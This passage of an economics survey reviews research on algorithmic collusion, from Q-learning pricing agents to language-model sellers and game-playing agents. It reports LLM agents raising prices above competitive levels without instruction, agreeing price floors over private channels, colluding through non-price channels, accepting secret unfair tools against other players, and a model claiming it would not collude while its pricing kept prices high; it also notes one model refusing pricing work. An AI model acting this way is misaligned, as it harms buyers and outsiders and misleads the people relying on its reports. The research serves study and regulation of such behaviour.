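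Δ also measures harm to buyers poorly. As the price approaches the monopoly level, profits level off while buyers' losses keep growing. Raising the price from 1.77 to 1.925 adds 0.033 to joint profit but costs buyers another 0.122. At a Δ of 0.86, buyers have suffered only 69% of the loss that full monopoly would cause them. Two pairs of agents with nearly the same Δ can therefore harm buyers by quite different amounts.

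### How much of the score comes from the menu

Thirteen of the 15 prices in the main experiment are above the competitive price. Den Boer and colleagues calculated that if both firms pick from this menu at random, the average price is 1.699 and the average profit is 0.2799, which gives a Δ of about 0.50. Two agents that have learned nothing would therefore score halfway between competitive and monopoly profit. If the menu were spread evenly around the competitive price, random choice would give each firm an average profit of 0.172, and Δ would be about −0.44.

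This matters for anyone who reads the score while agents are still exploring, but it does not explain the 0.85, which Calvano and colleagues measured after the random choices had practically stopped. The choice of menu changes Δ a good deal, but Δ stayed above 0.60 even when they tried a menu that reached down to just below cost.

Den Boer and colleagues' second objection is that the agents take too long to learn. With δ at 0.95, profits after period 165 contribute less than 0.1% of the present value of a firm's profits. The agents price almost entirely at random for those first 165 periods, and learning takes hundreds of thousands. At one setting in the middle of the range, it took 850,000 periods on average, or about eight years if a period lasts five minutes. A firm that discounted profits this steeply would gain almost nothing from the eventual collusion, so Δ, which measures only the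 final outcome, would badly overstate the software's value to the firm.

That is a good reason to doubt that a sensible firm would choose this software for its collusive potential, but it is less reassuring for buyers who arrive after prices have settled. Calvano and colleagues also found that prices start to rise well before learning is complete, and they suggest that firms might train their agents offline. However, agents trained offline then face unfamiliar partners. When the economists paired trained agents with new partners, Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It rose again as the agents adapted, and they settled in less than a tenth of the original time, with Δ somewhat below its original level.

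### When agents miss a better price

An agent can keep its price high because undercutting would provoke a costly response, or because it has wrongly estimated the payoff from undercutting and stopped trying it. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) calls the first case genuine collusion and the second spurious, a distinction it takes from later work by Calvano and colleagues. The paper also gives conditions under which ordinary Q-learning keeps prices high, and a lower bound on the probability of that outcome, for any number of firms and any finite menu of prices.

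An agent using the learning rule above can easily make this mistake. Early on, the rival's prices are mostly random, so the agent's estimates from that period are out of date once ε has faded. The agent updates a cell only when it charges the corresponding price. If the high price has even a slightly better estimate than the others, the agent keeps charging it and doesn't correct the outdated estimate for undercutting.

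Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, found that algorithms operating batteries quickly learned to make decisions that looked collusive, and showed that imperfect exploration could be the cause. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, attributed high profits at consumers' expense to the same problem. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) varied how much each of two agents explored, in nearly the same duopoly that Calvano and colleagues used. Prices often rose above the competitive level, but no collusion appeared when one agent always chose the price it estimated to be best and the other sometimes experimented. A survey by Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, cites a result that Q-learners do not collude at all if they explore enough.

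Xu and Zhao (2024) reach the same conclusion in theory. They find that if agents keep making occasional random choices, only strict Nash equilibria survive in the long run. In a strict equilibrium, each player would do worse by changing its move alone. Mutual defection is the only such equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, so they conclude that high prices come from insufficient learning.

Calvano and colleagues dispute this account of their result. The economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes showed that high prices disappear if an agent also updates the cells for prices it did not charge, using the profits those prices would have earned. In their reply, *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, Calvano and colleagues attribute the difference to how agents explore and maintain that agents exploring at random, as theirs do, learn genuinely collusive strategies.

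In the two-price game, a strategy is a choice of high or low price for each of four situations, so each agent has 16 possible strategies. This is few enough that den Boer and colleagues could work out every equilibrium, and there are at most three. In one, both firms always charge the low price. The other two include a punishment. Under grim trigger, both firms charge the high price until someone undercuts, then the low price forever after. Under win-stay-lose-shift, both charge the high price if their prices matched last period and the low price if they differed.

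In 1,000 simulated runs, 41% ended in win-stay-lose-shift, 2.4% in grim trigger and 3.6% in permanent low prices. The remaining 53% ended in pairs of strategies that were not an equilibrium, meaning at least one agent had a better option. Yet both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time. A count of cooperative moves would give these runs a high score, even though the agents learned a collusive equilibrium in only about 43% of them. That share is still too large to dismiss the whole phenomenon as a mistake.

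### Whether the response is a punishment

The forced price cut was supposed to tell genuine collusion from spurious. Den Boer and colleagues constructed a pair of strategies that passes this test without being collusive. Call the firms A and B. Both charge the high price after most situations, with one exception each:

- A charges the low price if it undercut B in the last period.
- B charges the low price if A undercut it in the last period.

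If A is forced to undercut once, both firms charge the low price in the next period and return to the high price in the period after that. A ends up worse off than if it had not undercut, as long as δ is above about 0.27. B appears to have punished A and then forgiven it, but A never responds when B undercuts. B could therefore earn 0.3679 a period instead of 0.3375 by always charging the low price, and it keeps to the high price only because it has not tried the alternative.

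Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, looked for the same weakness in trained agents. They trained 1,024 pairs in Calvano and colleagues' market, froze the tables, and repeated the forced price cut. The original pattern returned, with the rival lowering its price in 1,013 pairs and the one-period cut proving unprofitable in 92% of them. Their average score of 0.67 is not directly comparable with 0.85 because they measured prices instead of profits on the scale from competition to monopoly. A shared price that scores 0.67 gives a Δ of about 0.87.

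They then forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival cut its price, from 1.78 to 1.51 on average, and both prices then returned to their earlier levels. Other researchers had already observed this pattern. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that a rule punishing any departure from an agreed price could in principle produce it, but it would be odd for a cartel to punish a member for raising its price.

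The return to high prices was weak evidence too. In 914 of the pairs, all 225 possible situations led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices, so the agents would have returned there after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues found nearly the same thing in 92% of their runs and interpreted it as the agents restarting cooperation. But random tables also returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time. Trained tables did so 99% of the time and faster, so training has an effect, but a quick return is not by itself evidence of a threat.

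A threat has to make undercutting unprofitable. In the audit's most damaging test, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed each agent's best possible plan against its partner's frozen table, accounting for all of the partner's responses. That plan raised discounted profits by 17.5% on average. A single price cut followed by a return to the old table loses money, but a seller that thought further ahead would not return to it after one cut.

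Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their runs, both agents were playing a best response along the path they had settled on, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found this in only one pair out of 1,024. They attribute most of the gap to a difference in method, because as they read the Calvano paper, it checked changes to one move at a time. They also trained their agents for a fixed two million steps instead of waiting for the tables to settle. When they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the best plan still produced a gain of 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to establish how common the problem is, and the size of the gain evidently depends on how long the agents train.

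### High prices without threats

Some learning agents cannot threaten a rival because they do not react to its prices. Bandit algorithms, for instance, track only the profit from each of their own choices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite work by Hansen and colleagues in which such algorithms reached supracompetitive prices anyway. They also cite a model by Banchio and Mantegazza in which two agents' errors become correlated because each agent's profit depends on both agents' actions.

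The two-price game shows why correlation is enough. Suppose an agent simply records its average profit from each price, and the two firms' prices match in a share m of periods, whichever price it charges. The high price then brings mR + (1 − m)S on average, and the low price mP + (1 − m)T. The high price looks better when

m > (T − S) / [(T − S) + (R − P)] = 0.2499 / 0.3645 ≈ 0.69.

If the prices match more than about 69% of the time, the high price looks better in each agent's own records, even if neither agent has any information that a rival exists. The records are accurate as averages, but they are misleading about what would happen if one agent changed its price while the other firm did not.

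Such matching depends on the learning rule, since the memoryless Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' experiment made little extra profit. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) concerns the same kind of duopoly, with agents that avoid dominated choices, meaning choices that another option beats whatever the rival does. In the two-price game, such agents would not end up at the high price, because the low price earns more in any single period whichever price the rival sets.

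In the journal version of *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue that this sort of result requires so much advance coordination that it suggests an explicit cartel agreement. The firms must commit to the same algorithm, start it at the same time, and give it the same settings and menu of prices. They see no reason yet for competition authorities to be very suspicious of pricing software, except where firms use it to carry out an agreement or write collusion into the code. This is a serious objection to applying such results to markets, but it makes them more relevant to cooperation tests, because a test in which an agent plays a copy of itself meets all of these conditions.

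### Neither cooperation nor collusion

Two agents that charge 1.77 because they have never discovered that undercutting is profitable are not cooperating in the strategic sense. Cooperating in a social dilemma means passing up a gain for a better joint outcome, whether from goodwill or because the other side will respond. These agents pass up a gain that does not appear in their tables. Since collusion is a kind of cooperation, they are not colluding in the strategic sense either. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest calling this state a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent is right about what happens at the prices it charges but has never tested its beliefs about other prices.

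The agents' behaviour with other partners supports this reading. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from separate training runs, without further learning, the average score fell from 0.67 to 0.13. They also paired each agent with a partner that charged the cooperative price until someone undercut it. Within four periods, 77% of the agents undercut this partner and triggered permanent low prices. A benchmark that used such a partner would classify most of the agents as defectors, while one that used their training partners would rank them among the best cooperators. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) sensibly guards against the second error by redrawing any pair of policies that are identical or were trained together.

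So a high score for such a pair is wrong in two ways. It is a false positive about how the agents treat others, as in the earlier examples, and it overstates how well they can cooperate with anyone. Changing the partner exposes only the second error, because agents that carried a genuine punishment strategy from partner to partner would pass every such test and still harm buyers in each new market.

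At a price of 1.77, buyers' surplus is 0.449 instead of 0.715, whether the agents are enforcing a cartel or have stopped learning too early.

The distinction affects what a regulator can do. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes the traditional approach in the United States as a ban on backroom deals, which works only if there is a deal to find. Calvano and colleagues propose that authorities obtain suspect software and test it in a copy of the market. If the test found a real punishment strategy, removing it should lower prices. If the agents have only adapted to each other, bringing in a new competitor or retraining one side may be enough to lower them. The effect might not last, since the rematched agents in the 2020 experiment soon learned to charge high prices again.

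### Real markets and newer algorithms

Firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, so it is hard to say how often any of this happens outside simulations. Automated pricing is common. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in 2015, in which over a third of the vendors had automated their prices. But Bichler and colleagues see little evidence that Q-learning is widespread or important in practice.

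Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied the question at German petrol stations in a 2024 article in the *Journal of Political Economy*. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite it as evidence that competition changes measurably when firms adopt pricing algorithms. They also warn that market data record only what one group of algorithms did at the prices it reached. Such data do not show how a station's software would have responded to a price cut that no rival made. A rise in prices after adoption could therefore reflect punishment, a failure to learn or an agreement between the owners. An economist can estimate what drivers lost without knowing which explanation is right, but needs a credible figure for what the stations would otherwise have charged.

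Better learning could push prices in either direction. Dorner's review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes an experiment with a deep Q-network, which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network that can generalise from one price to similar ones. It learned to collude sooner than ordinary Q-learning but ended with lower profits. In *Collusion by mistake*, some more sophisticated algorithms exploited the seemingly collusive ones, which would tend to lower prices. But *Learning to Charge More* cites work by the economist Possnig on agents that choose quantities instead of prices. If those agents base their choices on more than the last period, they have a positive probability of reaching a collusive equilibrium.

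Even the number of prices available to the agents affects the result, though estimates of the effect differ. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number from 15 to 100, their score fell from 0.64 to 0.24, which corresponds to a Δ of about 0.37. Calvano and colleagues still found a Δ of 0.70 with 100 prices, but they let each run continue until the tables had stopped changing. A larger table takes longer to fill, so an audit that stops early may find competitive-looking prices that would have risen with more training.

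## Pricing agents built on language models

A language model can set prices from an instruction and a table of past prices, without the long training that Q-learners need, which makes it a more plausible tool for a firm. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two such agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. The agents reached supracompetitive prices within 300 periods without being told to collude. Later versions extend the paper, and the one from August 2026 includes a much newer model.

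### GPT-4 as a seller

Fish and colleagues kept the market's costs and demand but changed its scale. They multiplied quantities by 100, because "80.4 units sold" seemed more natural for a language model to read than 0.804. They also multiplied prices by 1, 3.2 or 10, in case the model responds to the size of the numbers. Divided by the price multiplier, the competitive and monopoly prices are still 1.473 and 1.925, and profits are 100 times as large as before.

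In every period, each agent receives a prompt with four parts:

- an instruction to maximise the user's profit in the long run;
- the cost of a unit, and a price above which no customer would buy;
- both firms' prices over the last 100 periods, with the agent's own sales and profits;
- two notes, one for plans and one for insights, which the model wrote in the previous period.

On each call, the model writes down its thoughts, rewrites its two notes and sets a price. The notes carry information forward because a language model keeps no memory between calls. The prompt does not include the demand formula, any mention of collusion or the fact that the competitor is also a program. The agents can communicate only through their prices.

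Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 after testing five models, each as a monopolist. Only GPT-4 found the monopoly price, and it did so in all three of its runs. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, once because its advice "could potentially manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers". Selecting for pricing skill therefore also excluded a model that had objected to possible harm to consumers.

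### A change of wording

The main experiment compared two versions of the instruction. Both told the agent to explore many pricing strategies. The first also told it not to do anything that undermines profitability. The second allowed risky or aggressive experiments and stated that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Each version had 21 runs, and the results come from the last 50 periods of each.

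Both versions led to supracompetitive prices. Prices were clearly higher with the first version, in some runs above the monopoly level, and profits were close to the monopoly profit. With the second, the average price was 1.689 and the average profit 28.62, which gives a Δ of 0.55. Agents with the first version also answered "yes" every time they were asked whether pricing below the competitor brings more sales, so the second version did not lower prices by supplying a missing fact.

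A score based only on the sellers would therefore be near 1 with one wording and 0.55 with the other. Fish and colleagues report prices and profits, which can be used with the demand formula to make a rough estimate of the buyers' loss. If both firms charged 1.689 in every period, the buyers' surplus would be 51.8, against 71.5 under competition. Variation around the same average price can only help buyers, because they buy more when prices fall and switch to the cheaper product. The outsider loss is therefore at most 19.7 a period, while the two sellers together gained 12.7.

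The effects of wording are hard to predict. In a third version, the economists told agents that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. In theory, less patient sellers should charge less, but the average price was 1.685, almost the same as without the change. The agents' plans were also 1.8 times as likely to include concerns about price wars, perhaps because mentioning the future in the instructions makes the model write about it.

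A merchant can't rule out collusion by asking the model directly. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it replied that it would not, but a merchant who relied on that answer could still end up with a pricing agent that keeps prices high.

### The part played by price wars

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues examined the agents' plans. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in these plans mentioned a price war. They converted each of the 239 into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with reference sentences for avoiding and for starting a price war. 221 were closer to the sentences for avoiding one, and about 60% of those came from runs with the first version of the prompt, where prices were higher.

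This is only a correlation, and a model's written reasons may not determine its price. The economists therefore returned to an early period of each run, replaced the agent's plans with a warning against price wars, erased its insights and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original run. When they inserted advice to undercut the competitor instead, it was 0.038 lower. They erased the insights in both cases, so the erasure alone cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

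The plans affect prices, but only by 0.039, about a twelfth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Fish and colleagues therefore call the concern about price wars a contributing factor.

Fish and colleagues also looked for signs that agents punish a low price. With the first version of the prompt, an agent whose competitor had charged 0.10 less lowered its own next price by about 0.01. With the second, the response was about 0.002. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments. It is weaker evidence than the forced price cuts in the Q-learning experiments, because a regression fits one slope to both price cuts and price rises, and a response of 0.01 to a cut of 0.10 would hardly deter anyone. But an agent may still keep its price high if it expects a cut to start a price war, even if its competitor would never start one.

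### Bidders instead of sellers

Fish and colleagues found a similar effect in auctions. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth v to each, and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. In a single auction, independent bidders would both bid v and earn nothing. In 12 runs, the prompt included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, and the average profit was 0.115v. In another 12, the reminder was that higher bids win more often, and the average profit was 0.006v.

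If both agents bid nothing and won equally often, each would earn v/2 on average. On a scale from 0 for independent bidding to 1 for this outcome, the agents score 0.23 with the first reminder and 0.01 with the second. The outsider here is the auctioneer, who is on the selling side of the market. The item always goes to a bidder who values it at v, so the auctioneer loses whatever the two bidders gain, which is 0.23v with the first reminder. The insiders' score can therefore measure the outsider's loss exactly, but only because the auction has a fixed sum to divide. In the pricing market, the buyers lose more than the sellers gain.

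### Newer models

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, set to a high level of reasoning and using the first version of the prompt. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the average profit 27.19, for a Δ of 0.43.

GPT-5.2 charged more on average than GPT-4 did under the second version of the prompt (1.79 versus 1.69), but its Δ was lower (0.43 versus 0.55). Two sellers who both charged 1.79 in every period would have a Δ of 0.89. GPT-5.2's Δ was lower than that because its prices varied, and uneven or very high prices reduce sellers' profits. Ranking the two set-ups by Δ would therefore make GPT-5.2 look like the more competitive seller, even though its average price was higher.

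Results for other recent models vary widely. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) covers nine model families and two prompts, one of which stresses competition. With the other prompt and two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 priced above the competitive level in 98.9% of rounds, with a median collusion score of 1.135. GPT-5 did so in every round, with a median of 0.536. Claude's median above 1 suggests that the score measures prices rather than profits, because average profit cannot exceed the monopoly profit. If so, Claude usually charged more than a monopolist would. For GPT-5, stressing competition lowered the median to 0.356 but left prices above the competitive level in 99.5% of rounds. These figures come from only three runs for Claude and five for GPT-5 with each prompt.

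The open-source models in that comparison mostly priced below the competitive level. Under the prompt that stressed competition, Llama-3.1 8B had a median score of −3.113 and sold below cost most of the time. Buyers pay less while this lasts, but a firm could not keep selling at a loss, and the low score is better evidence of poor business ability than of restraint towards buyers.

### Agents that can talk

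Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game for groups of three to eight Claude agents. All had the same wholesale cost, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, one agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which niches each would cover. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

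Anthropic then removed all direct channels. The agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public board on which every seller listed its prices. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, and it may well be, but sellers with identical costs who compete hard for the same buyers also tend to post identical prices, just above cost. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how far above cost the prices were. Anthropic gives no prices, profits or buyers' losses, so the harm to buyers is only implied. A measure that counted keeping to the agreed price floor as cooperation would give a score of 100% if no seller undercut the floor.

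The same research included a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their rewards. Someone who saw only that game might conclude that Claude agents cooperate poorly and are therefore unlikely to form a cartel.

Fish and colleagues mention a related result from Andon Labs, which makes Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business run by a language model. In a 2026 post about Claude Opus 4.6, Andon Labs reported that models that could communicate through channels other than prices used those channels to collude. Such an agent would look like a good manager if judged only on profit, since a successful price agreement raises profit just as good purchasing does.

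Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, varied communication in a more conventional market. Both work at CADE, Brazil's competition authority. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash and Sabiá-3, a model designed for Brazilian Portuguese, and ran the simulations in both English and Portuguese. In the simplest condition, agents saw only past prices. In another, each agent also had a persona that biased its decisions, and in a third, agents with personas could also talk.

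In simulation, pricing agents built on language models settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and the language of the simulation affected the outcome. Agents that could talk sometimes mimicked concern about collusion. Such remarks are unreliable evidence when scoring transcripts, because an agent can express concern and still charge a high price.

The study's benchmarks are a competitive price of 6 and a cartel price of 8. Each unit costs 2, and a firm that charges p while its rival charges r sells 1,400 − 200p + 100r units. Although these benchmarks concern only the sellers, the buyers' surplus follows from the same demand functions:

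| Price charged by both | Sellers' joint profit | Δ | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6,400 | 0 | 6,400 |
| 7 | 7,000 | 0.75 | 4,900 |
| 8 | 7,200 | 1 | 3,600 |

At the cartel price, the sellers gain 800 and the buyers lose 2,800, or 3.5 for each unit of profit the sellers gain. A seller-only score would correctly reflect that the agents had captured all the profit available to them, but it would leave out the buyers' losses.

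### Dividing a market

Sellers can also avoid competition by staying out of each other's markets. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, gave two firms two products, A and B, and let each firm decide how much of each to produce. More output of a product lowers its price, according to

price = 100 − total quantity / 2.

In the main setting, one firm makes product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, and the other has the opposite costs. Each of six models played 50 rounds with a copy of itself, without communication.

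They measured division of the market with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares. With two firms, it runs from 0.5, when they share a market equally, to 1, when one firm has it all. They measured harm to buyers by dividing the buyers' surplus by what it would be if the firms acted independently. In a representative run with GPT-4.1, the index reached 1 for both products, and the buyers' surplus was about 72.6% of what it would have been under competition.

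The demand and cost figures allow a comparison with the sellers' side. If each firm in this run made only its cheaper product and the two quantities were equal, the outcomes per round were roughly as follows.

| Outcome | Sellers' joint profit | Δ | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent firms | 2,889 | 0 | 2,689 | 5,578 |
| GPT-4.1 run | 3,594 | 0.99 | 1,952 | 5,546 |
| Full collusion | 3,600 | 1 | 1,800 | 5,400 |

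Total surplus barely changes in the GPT-4.1 run, with buyers losing 737 and sellers gaining 705, because each product now comes entirely from the firm that makes it more cheaply. As in the warehouse example, the collusion would barely affect a score based on total surplus, while a score based only on the sellers would be 0.99.

Many of the six models divided the markets, but only a few limited production enough to leave buyers worse off, so the index alone would exaggerate the harm for some models. GPT-4.1 agents still divided the markets when the researchers narrowed the cost difference to 49 versus 50, even though specialising then saved almost nothing.

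Lin and colleagues argue that the agents had an implicit understanding that re-entering a market would bring retaliation. Part of the behaviour has a simpler explanation in their prompt, which included the hint that making very little of a product, "or even none", may be justified if this yields more profit. An agent could drop its more expensive product by following that hint, without any theory of its rival. Lin and colleagues also report that agents never returned to a market they had left, yet they quote a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent that planned to return because its rival had cut production.

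### Sellers that use the same model

Experiments that pair a model with a copy of itself resemble a market in which both firms buy the same AI service. Cao and Hu (2026) study such a market theoretically in *LLM Collusion*. They describe the language model with two parameters. One is its tendency to recommend high prices, which changes as the developer retrains it. The other is how closely its outputs follow that tendency.

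In Cao and Hu's theory, competitive pricing is the only long-run outcome unless this second parameter exceeds a critical level. Collusive pricing is then also stable, and the market's starting point determines which of the two it reaches. Developers often try to make a model's answers consistent and reproducible, which in this theory can be enough to push a market past the critical level.

The two-price game from the previous section gives an idea of how such a threshold can arise, although it is not Cao and Hu's model. Suppose an AI service recommends the same price to both sellers, the high one and the low one equally often. Each seller follows the recommendation with probability f and otherwise does the opposite. Their prices then match with probability

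f² + (1 − f)².

In that game, the high price looked better in a seller's own records when prices matched more than about 69% of the time. Prices here match that often when f is slightly above 80%. Sellers who follow the advice less often than that will learn that undercutting earns more.

The theory concerns prices, and the buyers' loss would depend on market demand. A score based only on the sellers could be low or high for the same two sellers using the same service, depending on the model's initial tendency.

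### Sellers that use different models

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested markets where firms use different models. He extended the logit market of the earlier experiments to four sellers and used inexpensive models from four developers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Some markets had four copies of one model, some had two copies each of two models, and some had one copy of each model. He ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods, with reasoning at the lowest available setting and no communication.

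Lee also measured the buyers' surplus, so readers can compare the sellers' score with the buyers' outcome. The table shows averages over the last 50 periods, with amounts per potential buyer per period.

| Sellers | Δ | Average price | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive baseline | 0 | 1.33 | 1.02 |
| Joint monopoly | 1 | 2.05 | 0.36 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0.50 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 0.24 |
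| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0.86 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0.29 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 0.35 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.81 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 0.96 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 0.98 |

Markets with four GPT agents and markets with two GPT and two DeepSeek agents have almost the same Δ, −0.15 and −0.11. Reading these values as signs of competition would be correct for the mixed markets but badly wrong for the GPT-only markets, where prices drifted so high that many buyers left, which hurt the sellers as well. Buyer surplus was 0.29 in the GPT-only markets and 0.96 in the mixed markets.

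The average price is also an unreliable substitute. Two of the mixed markets had average prices of 1.56 and 1.55, but their buyers' surplus differed by 0.15. Prices varied more in the market with GPT agents, and buyers gained from the low ones.

In four of the 20 runs with four Gemini agents, every agent kept the opening price of 3.00. Each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition, and the buyers' surplus, calculated from the demand formula, was only about 0.02. The agents nevertheless described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, and a score that counted high prices as cooperative moves would also rate these runs as cooperative. The buyers are worse off than under a cartel, but this isn't collusion in the sense used here because the sellers lose too.

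Lee traces the differences to the models' opening prices and to when they stop adjusting. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. All four models changed their prices often in the first 30 periods, but Gemini and Claude almost stopped after that. When a rival newly undercut them, Gemini lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time and Claude only 18%, so high prices in these markets evidently did not depend on reliable punishment.

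This also affects scores for individual agents. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, Gemini charged an average of 1.85 and DeepSeek 1.79. The lower price gave DeepSeek a Δ of 0.87, against 0.59 for Gemini, although Gemini's high opening price had kept prices high across the market. The two scores therefore don't show which agent did more to raise prices for buyers.

Using different models does not by itself protect buyers. Δ averaged 0.31 across mixed markets and 0.40 across single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding Gemini to a DeepSeek market seemed to raise Δ, while markets with one of each model were close to competitive. The evidence for most individual mixtures is weak because each combination had only 20 runs. After Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the seven effects of mixing remained significant in his main test, though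 the effect for markets with one of each model remained significant in a second test.

### When agents price competitively

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, looked for conditions that break up high prices. They used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model, and varied one condition at a time. Two agents with a long planning horizon settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. The other pairings and groups gave these results:

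| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two with a short horizon | about 0% |
| One with a long horizon, one with a short | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One language model, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One larger and one smaller language model | 21% |
| Three with a long horizon | 36% |
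| Four with a long horizon | 11% |
| Five with a long horizon | 3% |

Keppo and colleagues attribute the effect of different horizons to patience, since the threat of a price war cannot deter a seller that cares little about later profits. Separately, an agent that does not see its competitor's past prices cannot reliably tell when the competitor has undercut it.

Telling agents to maximise profit over a short period worked for Keppo and colleagues, while telling GPT-4 to prefer earlier profits had no visible effect. One likely reason is that the first instruction is more definite. The models also differ, so a direct test would have to give both instructions to the same model.

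Adding sellers does not reliably prevent collusion either. Five agents priced almost competitively in this experiment, but Anthropic's groups of up to eight agents agreed on price floors when they could talk. Lee's markets with four Claude agents reached a Δ of 0.79 without communication.

The result for Q-learners fits the idea that agents need to understand each other's prices. According to Keppo and colleagues, Q-learners cannot interpret the high prices that language models set to try to start cooperation. The researchers link this to the German petrol station study mentioned above, which found higher margins only where all local competitors had adopted pricing algorithms. They measure harm as the rise in price above the competitive level, which implies losses for buyers, but they do not calculate those losses. A score based on the sellers' payoffs would be close to zero for the pairs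 and groups that priced competitively, even though buyers do best there.

The information that agents receive also matters. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) compares several ways of setting up the agents. Prices ended up near the monopoly level in some setups and converged to the competitive baseline in others, where the agents saw rivals' prices and a summary of past prices. The paper suggests that these conditions make it harder to coordinate on high prices. Visible prices may therefore not always help a cartel, even though Anthropic's agents used a public board to match prices.

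Buyers in these set-ups seem to have got lower prices because the sellers could not coordinate or did not value the future enough to try. The remaining option is to tell agents not to collude. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction. But in an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, which Lee summarises, a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion between firms that chose quantities, while external enforcement did. Because the models and markets differ, these results do not show which kind of prohibition works, but they do suggest testing an agent's prices after the instruction rather than trusting it to comply.

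## Collusion among language-model agents outside pricing

When sellers raise their prices together, a demand formula links their gain to the buyers' loss. No such formula applies to agents that play games, divide up work or review each other's code. These agents can seriously harm others while gaining nothing, or gain a great deal while others lose very little, so a score based on the agents' own payoffs can be wrong in more ways than in a market. *Colosseum* cites a case of such harm outside simulations, the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents cooperated closely at an outsider's expense.

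### Accepting an unfair advantage

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* tests whether agents will accept a means of colluding if offered one. Four agents play one of two games. In Liar's Bar, players take turns laying one to three cards face down and claiming that the cards match a target. Only the next player may challenge the claim. Whoever loses a challenge pulls the trigger of a revolver with one bullet in six chambers, and play continues until one player is left. Players score points for surviving, catching bluffs and emptying their hands unchallenged.

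In Cleanup, the agents pick apples in an orchard beside a river, and each apple earns a point. Pollution builds up in the river and eventually stops apples from growing. An agent that cleans the river earns nothing for it, although everyone benefits from the new apples. Agents can also "zap" a neighbour, which freezes it for five steps.

The researchers offered one agent a secret tool, either a private channel to another player or strategic hints that only the pair would see. If the agent accepted, it named a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner accepted too. In the standard offer, the researchers told the agent that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players.

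Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools in at least 98% of offers. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every time. In its explanations, GPT-4.1 often acknowledged the unfairness, but it accepted anyway because of the strategic benefit.

The models refused less often when the researchers described the same tools in neutral words that left out the unfairness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also refused tools that all players could use on equal terms, so its original refusals are poor evidence of concern for the other players.

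Newer models were no more consistent. When the prompt mentioned no observer, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 always accepted the neutrally described channel. When the channel was described as unfair, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted it in 6% of offers, GPT-5.5 in 10%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 0% and Claude Opus 5 in 100%. Claude Opus 5 always refused the hints when they were described as unfair, so even a single model's answer depended on the tool.

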